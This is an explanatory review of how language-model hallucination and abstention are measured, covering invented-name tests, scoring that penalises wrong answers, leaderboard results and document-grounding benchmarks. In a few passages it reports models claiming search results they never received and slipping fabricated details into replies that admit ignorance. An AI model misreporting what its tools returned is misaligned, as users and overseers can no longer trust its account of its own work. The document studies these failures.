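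Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, though, because asking when a term originated also takes its existence for granted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 2.26% of those questions. Jung and Gonen suggest that how tightly the question constrains the answer also matters. A question about when a term originated calls for a specific date, whereas a model can put together a plausible meaning from the parts of the term. Questions about a term's etymology, uses and related concepts are similarly open-ended, and models fabricated more on these than on dates and places.

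The rates for dates and places may also understate how often models accepted the term. One of Jung and Gonen's finer categories of abstention covers replies that decline to give a date or place but still treat the thing as real, such as a reply that a concept did not emerge at any single moment. The understatement would occur if the main judge also classed such replies as abstentions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted non-existent entities about as often when asked whether they existed (29.33%) as when asked what they were (28.59%). A user who first asks "Is this a real event?" about an invented one would still get a false yes almost three times in ten.

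### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

Jung and Gonen tested five sizes of Qwen 3. Averaged over terms, entities and the four main questions, the false acceptance rate fell from 21% for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to 7% for the 14-billion model, then rose to 18% for the largest (32 billion). For Llama 3, it rose from 8% at 8 billion parameters to 22% at 70 billion. In HalluLens, Llama-3.1-70B also did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, but the 405-billion model did best of all. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) also found the 70-billion model worse than the 8-billion and 405-billion models on questions about things that a supplied document doesn't mention.

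Post-training may matter more than size. Llama-3.3-70B had an average false acceptance rate of 41% on HalluLens, compared with 24% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, mostly did well on direct questions about existence and badly on the rest. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B accepted 9% of invented terms as real when asked whether they existed and 67% when asked what they meant. This fits with AbstentionBench, a broader test of unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason made them abstain less. But Jung and Gonen compared different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the results.

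GPT-OSS 20B seemed to do better with more reasoning effort. Its false acceptance rate on questions about the meaning of invented terms fell from 55% at low effort to 41% at medium effort. However, the rates cover only the replies it finished before reaching the length limit, and the unfinished replies might have been quite different. At medium effort, it finished 80% of its replies about meaning and 25% of those about place. At high effort, it finished almost none outside the existence questions.

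Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *HalluHard* by testing the same model with and without reasoning. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with reasoning on, especially on questions about obscure real subjects. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

Training on specialist texts had no consistent effect either. MedGemma 4B, Google's medical model, accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral accepted 76%, compared with 67% for the Mistral model it is based on. SaulLM, a legal model also based on Mistral, accepted 90% of invented legal terms, while its base model accepted 64%. On this evidence, a hospital or law firm would have to test whether a specialist model can tell real terms in its field from invented ones.

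### Why the test needs real names too

A model that replied "I have no information about that" to every question would have a perfect false acceptance rate of zero. Researchers therefore have to ask about both real and invented names to find out whether a model can distinguish them.

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), researchers asked chatbots whether particular real US court cases existed, and the models generally answered correctly. The researchers then asked about invented cases. GPT-3.5 said that 66% of the invented Supreme Court cases and 97% of the invented district court cases existed, so its good results on real cases could have come from a habit of answering yes. GPT-4 said that no more than 7% of the invented cases existed at any level of court.

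A simple measure of selectivity is

selectivity = abstention rate on invented names − abstention rate on real names.

If a model abstains at random, the difference between its abstention rates on invented names and on real subjects is zero, however often it abstains. HalluLens has no exact control for this, but its PreciseWikiQA questions about real subjects provide a rough one. GPT-4o abstained on 58% of the invented names and 4% of the questions about real subjects, a difference of 54 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, which comes second in the table of false acceptance rates, abstained on 87% and 83%, a difference of only 4 points. Claude 3 Haiku abstained slightly more on the real subjects than on the invented names.

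The comparison is unfair to cautious models because the two tests use different kinds of questions. PreciseWikiQA questions are about obscure details, and a model that correctly identifies a film as real may still be unable to give its rank in a critics' survey. A better control for "Penapis lusitanica" would be the same request about a real bee from the same database.

Jung and Gonen also asked the same kinds of questions about real concepts, using terms and entities that occur at least 500 times in Dolma. Many of the models abstained often on invented names and seldom on common real ones. But the three that had done best on the invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on the real ones. Jung and Gonen think these models' low false acceptance rates may come partly from a general tendency to abstain.

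Guo and Tan had the same problem with LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model. In a HalluLens test, it accepted 39% of the invented names as real, while Ling-mini-2.0, a conventional model, accepted 80%. Of LLaDA's 1,215 abstentions, 564 used the phrase "As of now, there is no" and another 297 used "It appears there may be a misunderstanding". The wording of Ling's abstentions varied much more. Guo and Tan can't tell whether LLaDA is better at detecting when it lacks information or learned in training to use stock denials. Asking it about real species and counting how often the same phrases appeared would help to distinguish between these explanations.

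### Invented names as a stand-in for rare ones

Many users ask about uncommon diseases or little-known laws, but it is hard to test a model on thousands of rare subjects because someone has to find the right answers. Jung and Gonen propose invented names as a substitute, although few users ask about things that don't exist. They compared abstention on invented names with abstention on rare concepts, which they define as real concepts with no more than 15 matches in Dolma.

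The comparison of abstention rates covers 64 combinations of eight models, two sets of names and four kinds of question. The rate for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts and 0.322 with the rate for common ones. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variance, which is 57% for rare concepts and 10% for common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for instance by expressing uncertainty or guessing that the name was mistyped.

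The two rates can be correlated even if one is always much higher than the other. Fan and colleagues found such a difference when they asked models about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure, using the same wording for both. Models abstained more on the invented ones and hallucinated more on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data usually contains enough about an obscure painting to make a guess worthwhile, but nothing about an invented one.

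A result from HalluLens may support the same conclusion. Bang and colleagues grouped the cities and countries in their questions by how often books mention them. The false acceptance rate for moderately well-known places is the lowest according to the main text but the highest according to the appendix. The appendix is probably right, since both passages explain why models would hallucinate more about such places. Bang and colleagues attribute this to models having enough information about a famous city to reject an invented shop there, and so little about an obscure one that they can detect the gap.

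A low false acceptance rate also doesn't mean that a model is accurate about real subjects. Jung and Gonen measured only whether models answered questions about rare concepts, not whether the answers were correct. *Apertus 1.5* reports that abstention on invented names more than tripled in its 8-billion-parameter model, but errors on short questions about real subjects did not improve. The model had not learned to recognise which facts it was missing about familiar names.

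### Fabrication inside an abstention

A model can deny that one thing exists and then invent another. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models abstained, and 23 of them made specific claims about related subjects. They checked these claims on the web and found something false or non-existent in 11 of the 64 replies (17.2%).

Asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be any well-documented event of that name. It then added an also fabricated claim that a train derailment near the airport in Atlanta had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. False acceptance rates don't count errors of this kind. The sample is small, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 28%, but even 10% would matter to someone who becomes less careful after seeing the model admit its ignorance.

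### Proving that something does not exist

All these results depend on the named things not existing, and a failed search can't prove that. ITIS does not list every species. Dolma contains nothing later than 2023, and an exact-match search misses a real thing that goes by a slightly different name. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some of their concepts may exist.

Two of the published examples of non-existent things are doubtful. The first is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a deworming drug that can damage the skin of people who take cocaine mixed with it, so a model that explains the phrase as a skin reaction to levamisole has given it a sensible meaning. The second is "Ava Tropical depression", although a cyclone named Ava struck Madagascar in January 2018. Such cases would make models look worse than they are, but they are probably a small minority because most random combinations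 are far less meaningful.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used invented cities, countries, drugs and diseases, with names that a program built from letter patterns in real ones. The researchers checked the names against specialist databases and the web, but they describe them only as deliberately unfamiliar and do not claim to have shown that the training data lack them. Such a claim would be better supported for OLMo-7B, because it was trained on the same version of Dolma that Jung and Gonen searched, so an exact match in its pretraining data would have shown up.

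A user who misspells a real name also asks about something that doesn't exist, and the most useful reply suggests the intended name. Jung and Gonen's judge can count that reply as abstention, which seems right, since a test that rewarded only flat denial would favour a less helpful model. Models seem to handle misspellings much better than plausible inventions. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on impossible programming requests. The models fabricated an answer on 14% of prompts with a misspelled package name, but on 94% of prompts with an invented package for JavaScript's npm index, where nothing in the name looked wrong.

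### Web search and the models of 2026

Most major chatbots can now search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps with invented names, probably because the search finds nothing, which leads the model to abstain. They did not measure the effect. They expect search to help less with rare real terms, which return a few results that the model may misdescribe, and they expect privacy or security to rule it out in some settings.

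Whether a model abstains from answering depends heavily on what its search tool returns when it has nothing relevant. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests this with questions that the searchable documents cannot answer. When the tool declined to return results and explained why, a Claude Haiku model and Qwen3-8B abstained on an average of 83.7% of the questions. When it declined without explaining, they abstained on 79.5%. Search-R1, a model trained to use search, abstained on fewer than 1%. In 72% of the cases where the tool had declined and the model answered wrongly, the model's reasoning described a finding it had never received. In one case, it wrote "I found out that" after the tool had declined four times in a row.

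In the same test, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often answered from memory, and they answered 39% of the questions correctly without any supporting passage. That is a good result for questions about real things, but memory can't help with invented ones, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would respond to Storyhouse.

Searching can also find text that supports a made-up thing, as it did with bixonimania. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates a network of AI agents in which one writes posts promoting something that does not exist, then measures how often models recommend it. Claude Opus 5 did so 15.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 35.5%. After another search, the rates fell only to 13.1% and 30.1%.

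There is less direct evidence on how these newer models handle invented names. The models that Jung and Gonen tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiments with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 measure related behaviour under different conditions. In the closest comparison, Fan and colleagues found that recent models usually struggle more with obscure real subjects than with wholly invented ones. That doesn't establish how they would handle HalluLens's mixed species names, which GPT-4o accepted about four times out of five.

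## Tests that deduct points for wrong answers, and how current models score

HalluLens reports wrong answers and abstentions separately, so readers have to decide how to weigh one against the other. Some other closed-book tests fix the weighting in advance by deducting points for wrong answers but not for blanks. A model that knows less can then outscore one that knows more but guesses.

### SimpleQA

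In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues later used in their experiment. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A question stayed in the set only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong and a second trainer independently gave the same answer as the first. After a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty.

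A judge model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and "Wout Weghorst" is correct. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect, even if it expresses uncertainty. A reply that tells the user to look up the answer counts as not attempted.

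Bang and colleagues explain how to use these grades as a rough measure of hallucination. The share of attempts that are wrong is the hallucination rate when the model answers, and the share of questions graded "not attempted" is the false refusal rate. GPT-4o abstained on 1% of the questions and got 61% of its attempts wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 35% and got 56% of its attempts wrong.

Wei and colleagues combine the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that were correct. Like LongWiki's F1, it rewards guessing, in GPT-4o's case whenever a guess had more than about a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the loophole, which Kalai had pointed out to them, and suggest deducting a fixed number of points for each wrong answer instead. They did not publish scores on that basis, but their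 results are enough to calculate them. These are six of the eight models they tested, in percent, with the last column deducting one point per wrong answer:

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 29.3 | −13.4 |
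| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 | −81.9 |

GPT-4o has the second-highest F-score, but with the deduction it falls below Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only one question in twenty correctly. All eight models would have scored higher by leaving the whole test blank. Wei and colleagues deliberately chose questions that were hard, particularly for GPT-4, so this doesn't mean that these models were wrong more often than right in ordinary use.

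### A revised SimpleQA

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found wrong reference answers and a lot of repetition in SimpleQA. For example, 119 of its questions ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates, questions with ambiguous or disputed answers, and questions whose sources came from publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their pages.

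They also changed how numerical answers are marked. The original judge marked a model wrong for answering that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, when the reference answer was 2,111,578. The revised answer key accepts anything within about 5% of that figure and has narrower ranges for smaller quantities.

Removing bad questions made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues compensated by favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, and dropping some that all three got right. This puts those three models, and perhaps closely related ones, at a disadvantage. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and Claude Opus 4's was 4.0 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was slightly higher.

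Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score of the 13 models. It attempted 98.9% of the questions and answered 55.3% of all questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 came seventh, attempting 35.5% and answering 19.2% correctly. If each wrong answer lost a point, Gemini would still come first, with 11.7 points per hundred questions, and Opus would rise to fourth with 2.9. Opus would overtake Gemini only if each wrong answer lost more than about 1.3 points. Opus gave 16 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with Gemini's 44, because it attempted fewer questions. Its attempts were no more reliable than Gemini's, as both models got a little under half of them wrong.

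All these scores are for models without search. Haas and colleagues report that performance on SimpleQA Verified is nearly perfect with search and other tools, so a developer's SimpleQA score for its own model means little unless the developer also states whether the model could search. Scores from two companies are comparable only if the companies used the same questions, judge and tools. OpenAI and Google each tested their rivals' models in the same way as their own, which makes these results more useful than most self-reported figures, although in both cases the company that designed the test also made the top-scoring model.

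### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a test whose main score deducts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, then revised or discarded those that were unclear, too easy or about the source itself, such as a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

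The models have no search tool. The AA-Omniscience instructions tell them to give only the answer, and state that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly. PreciseWikiQA includes no such advice. But the AA-Omniscience instructions don't state how many points a model loses for a wrong answer, so the test only partly follows the recommendation of Kalai and colleagues.

A judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The main score is

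Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of abstentions. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The one-point penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate":

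hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This measure counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, whether or not the training data supported it. Its denominator includes abstentions, unlike that of HalluLens's hallucination rate when answering. It estimates how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining.

Three imaginary models, each answering 100 questions, show how far the measures can diverge:

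| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Abstains when unsure | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 17% |
| Rarely answers | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 11% | 50% |

The first two models both have 50% accuracy, so they would tie on an accuracy leaderboard. The second is much safer to use because it abstains on 40 questions that the first answers wrongly. The model that rarely answers has the lowest AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, yet half of its answers are wrong, so that rate is useful only alongside accuracy. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

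Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and an index of 16, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an accuracy of 55% and an index of 33. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to 22% while accuracy hardly changed.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate at 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning it answered about half of all the questions incorrectly. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. The leader varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, software engineering and the humanities,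 GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues concede this weakness and suggest that a future version might deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 rather than zero. But the smaller deduction would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above one third, so it is hard to defend in law or medicine.

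### KGHaluBench: similar knowledge, different abstention

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models on questions built from Wikidata, a large public database of facts. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words on a randomly chosen subject, including three specific facts. One prompt asks about Robin Williams and requires his occupation, place of birth and children. Each model received ten rounds of 150 questions.

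The first stage of grading sorts replies into abstentions, replies that broadly match a reference description of the subject, and replies that don't, which Robertson and colleagues count as hallucinations. The second stage checks the three facts in each matching reply and gives one point for each correct fact. An abstention gets one point, so answering is worthwhile if the expected number of correct facts is more than one. This resembles the version of Kalai and colleagues' scheme that gives points for abstaining instead of deducting them for errors.

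Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models from 2024, gave matching replies equally often, but one abstained far more than the other. These are shares of all questions, in percent:

| Model | Matched the description | Abstained | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.80 | 31.20 | 30.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.80 | 2.53 | 58.67 |

Excluding abstentions, the hallucination rates are 43.64% for Llama and 60.21% for Gemma. In replies that passed the first stage, both models got slightly more than half of the specific facts wrong, so neither had a clear advantage in detailed knowledge. Llama seems to have abstained mostly on subjects it would otherwise have got wrong, since random abstention would also have removed some of its matching replies. In HalluLens, by contrast, it abstained almost as often on real subjects as on invented ones. The questions may explain this difference, because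 a general overview is easier to attempt than an obscure detail.

The first stage is also fairly crude, combining a measure of similar meaning with a count of shared words, and it agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time. It could fail a reply that describes the right person in unusual terms, or pass one that invents a plausible career.

Among the newer models, GPT-5-mini abstained on 49.67% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 49.40%. Robertson and colleagues warn that abstaining so often can make a model much less useful, and propose that a model should at least point the user to a reliable source. Models that abstained often were not always more reliable. GPT-5-mini failed the first stage on 8% of the questions it attempted, but OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b, which abstained on 56%, failed on 50%. GPT-4.1 abstained on less than 1% and failed on 11%, presumably because it recognised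 most of the subjects.

### The leading models of autumn 2026

AA-Omniscience covers the leading commercial models, while the newer HalluLens results cover only Apertus 1.5 and diffusion models. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of AA-Omniscience without the questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis, most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

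Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score, the new name for the index, of 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, less than a quarter of Fable 5.1's errors.

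Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It is not among the top three by net score, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. It might still be the best choice for a user who can look up whatever it leaves out. A user with no other source would probably prefer Fable 5.1, if wrong answers do little harm.

Artificial Analysis publishes a tenth of the questions and keeps the rest private. Developers could train on the public ones, deliberately or not, but so far there is little sign that this has affected scores. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the public and private questions was 0.2 points, and the correlation was 0.991.

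### Whether newer models know more or abstain more

Both changes have reduced wrong answers, but how much each contributed varies by company. The table shows how each company's models have scored on AA-Omniscience, using rounded accuracies and index scores from Jackson and colleagues and from Artificial Analysis. Most of the figures for wrong answers and in the last two columns are calculated from those rounded numbers, so they may be off by a point or two. All figures are percentages.

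| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (new version) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

Anthropic's models improved because they knew more. Fable 5.1 got nearly twice as many questions right as Claude 4.1 Opus and abstained much less. It also gave fewer wrong answers overall, because it had fewer questions left to get wrong. But when it lacked the right answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one instead of abstaining, so its hallucination rate rose from about 49% to 73%.

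Google's models show the opposite pattern. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed Gemini 3 Pro's lead in late 2025 mainly to accuracy, with hallucination rates still high. Since then accuracy has barely changed, and nearly all the improvement has come from abstaining more often. Because the questions changed, the size of the last drop, from 22% to 5%, is uncertain. But the removal of easy questions can't explain the drop, since it should have made errors more common.

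OpenAI's models improved first by knowing more and then partly by abstaining more. GPT-5.5 knew much more than GPT-5 but abstained even less. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had an index of 44 on the old version in September 2026. Its accuracy can't have been above 65%, because the top three places for accuracy went to Claude entries with 65% or more. It must therefore have got at most about 21% of the questions wrong, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5, and abstained or given partly correct answers on at least 14%, compared with 6%.

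The measured growth in knowledge is probably somewhat exaggerated. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on leading models of 2025 and used the results to make the final set difficult, which lowers those models' scores more than later models' scores. Later knowledge cutoffs explain little of the gain, because fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on information first published in 2025.

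The leaderboard can also contain mistakes. In March 2026 it showed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which would mean the model gave no wrong answers. The launch results imply that it answered nearly a third of the questions wrongly, so the 0% was probably due to missing data.

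## Claims that a supplied document does not support

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so closed-book tests need a stand-in for it. When a model works from a document in its prompt, the tester has the same text and can check every claim against it.

Besides contradicting the document or adding details to it, a model can answer a question the document doesn't address or leave out something important. Suppose a user pastes in a report of a drug trial in which the patients' blood pressure fell but twelve of them fainted. If the user asks what the drug costs and the report doesn't mention it, any price the model gives is unsupported. A summary that leaves out the fainting could do more harm than an invented price, but it contains no hallucination by HalluLens's definition because the report supports every sentence in it.

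HalluLens uses three existing tests for this kind of error, HHEM, ANAH 2.0 and FaithEval. Bang and colleagues generated new questions for the closed-book tests but not for this kind, because a model that writes or grades the answers may itself misread the document. This reason is not entirely convincing, since a language model also wrote the PreciseWikiQA reference answers from a supplied text, and nearly all of those were correct.

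### Summaries

The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) is a program trained to score how consistent a summary is with its article, on a scale from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara, a company that sells HHEM to businesses, has used it since 2023 to run a public leaderboard of language models.

By December 2024, large models rarely made unsupported claims when summarising a supplied document. Bang and colleagues give hallucination rates of 1.5% for GPT-4o, 3.9% for Llama-3.1-405B and 5.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is about a fiftieth the size of the 405B model. Only very small models did badly, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a rate of 25.2%. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse when it had to answer from memory, getting almost half of its attempts wrong on PreciseWikiQA.

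In late 2025 Vectara replaced the test with a harder one. It has more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000. They include law, medicine and technical manuals, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. Vectara instructs the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary to a fifth of the original's length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 3.3%. Several more capable models did much worse, including Gemini 3 Pro (13.6%) and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 (all above 10%). Vectara describes these as "thinking" models. They may draw more of their own conclusions, which the instructions forbid even when sound, but Vectara did not test this explanation.

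Summary length probably also matters, because HHEM gives one verdict per summary. If each claim has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a summary with 5 claims has a 2.5% chance of containing an error, and one with 40 claims has an 18% chance. Two models with the same error rate per claim could therefore get different scores if one writes longer summaries. Vectara also found higher hallucination rates for longer articles.

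Vectara has a commercial interest in the results, and it ends its announcement of the new edition by recommending its own detector and correction tool. The articles are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

Vectara's researchers have acknowledged that detectors have limitations. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), they introduced FaithJudge, which gives a judge model examples of hallucinations that people have marked. It covers summaries, question answering and turning data into prose. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 15.85% for GPT-4o, compared with 1.5% on HHEM, and 16.44% for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 4.0% on HHEM. The 1.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o departed from a document in general. The gap doesn't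 mean that either model got worse, because the tasks, source texts and grader all differ.

### Sentences and phrases

ANAH 2.0 (Gu and colleagues, 2024) grades each sentence of an answer separately. Unlike a single verdict, this shows how much of the answer is wrong. The model being tested answers a question from accurate reference documents, and a program trained for the task labels each sentence as contradictory, unverifiable or free of hallucination. HalluLens counts both contradictory and unverifiable sentences as intrinsic hallucinations.

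The score is the share of sentences that contain a hallucination. Among the open models that Bang and colleagues mention, it ranged from 5.33% for Qwen1.5-14B to 58.16% for LLaMA-7B. They attribute LLaMA-7B's score mainly to differences between languages. Some of the documents come from Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia, so the score may partly reflect the model's poor Chinese.

In RAGTruth (Niu and colleagues, 2024), human annotators marked the exact words in model responses that conflicted with the supplied passages or had no support in them. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1998 and the model writes that the mayor opened it in 1998, the annotators would mark only the mention of the mayor. These marks are useful for training and testing programs that highlight doubtful phrases for a reader.

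The marks are less useful for comparing new models because they apply only to the original responses, which came from six models. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) therefore had to study the old responses instead of having the models answer again. The researchers also reduced the marks to one verdict per response. Responses averaged 194 tokens, and a response failed if it contained a single marked phrase, even a true one.

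### FACTS Grounding

A model could do well on all of these measures by writing very little. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples, adds a check for this. Each human-written prompt combines a request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe a second version with the same prompts and new judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

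Grading has two stages. In one, each judge decides whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support, and a single unsupported claim fails the response. In the other, the judges decide whether the response properly addresses the request. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the reply that the company "faced challenges" is faithful to the report but fails this stage because it is useless. This stage catches obvious omissions, but it would probably miss the drug summary that leaves out the fainting, because that summary looks like a full answer.

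These are some of the results from December 2025, in percent, next to the same models' accuracy on FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test:

| Model | FACTS Grounding | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
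| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

A model's knowledge is largely separate from its ability to keep to a supplied document (grounding). Across all 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between knowledge and grounding scores is only 0.28. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on knowledge but about five points lower on grounding, a difference larger than the margin of error.

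The judges are a weak point. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and the published precision and recall figures imply that people rated 252 of the responses as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the ungrounded responses and failed 42 of the grounded ones, while GPT-5 passed 22 and failed 69. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the human ratings 79% of the time, more often than Gemini (76%) or GPT-5 (72%), but it would have caught none of the ungrounded responses. Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by a measure that gives the grounded and ungrounded categories equal weight, on which both judges scored about 65 out of 100.

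If the judges made errors at these rates on every model, a model that never departed from the document would score about 78% at the grounding stage, and one that always did would score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74% would then be close to the maximum. These limits are rough, because the error rates must vary from model to model. The four highest scores belong to models from Google and OpenAI, which also made the judges. Judge models tend to favour their own output, and using two of them only partly guards against this. But OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came last, so a judge's preference for its own company's models can't explain the whole ranking.

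o3 performed very differently in a University of Hong Kong test that scored factual accuracy and faithfulness separately. It got 49 for factual accuracy and a perfect 100 for faithfulness. How closely a model appears to keep to its source depends heavily on how long and demanding the task is, and on who grades it.

### Documents that are wrong or have no answer

The problems in FaithEval (Ming and colleagues, 2024) are difficult because of the documents supplied with them. There are about 4,900 problems, most of them adapted from existing question-answering tests. In some, the document doesn't contain the answer, and the model should reply that the answer is unknown. In others, several documents support different answers. The rest have "counterfactual" documents, which contradict common knowledge.

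Software marks a reply as correct if it contains the expected answer. For unanswerable questions, strict scoring accepts only one wording, such as "unknown", while looser scoring also accepts similar expressions. Bang and colleagues report that models often gave confident wrong answers when the document lacked the right one, which led to performance gaps of 13.6% to 68.4%. Newer models were not necessarily more faithful.

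In the counterfactual problems, a model has to write something false to be faithful to the document. In HalluLens's example, the document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Bang and colleagues report that models often rely on common knowledge instead of the document.

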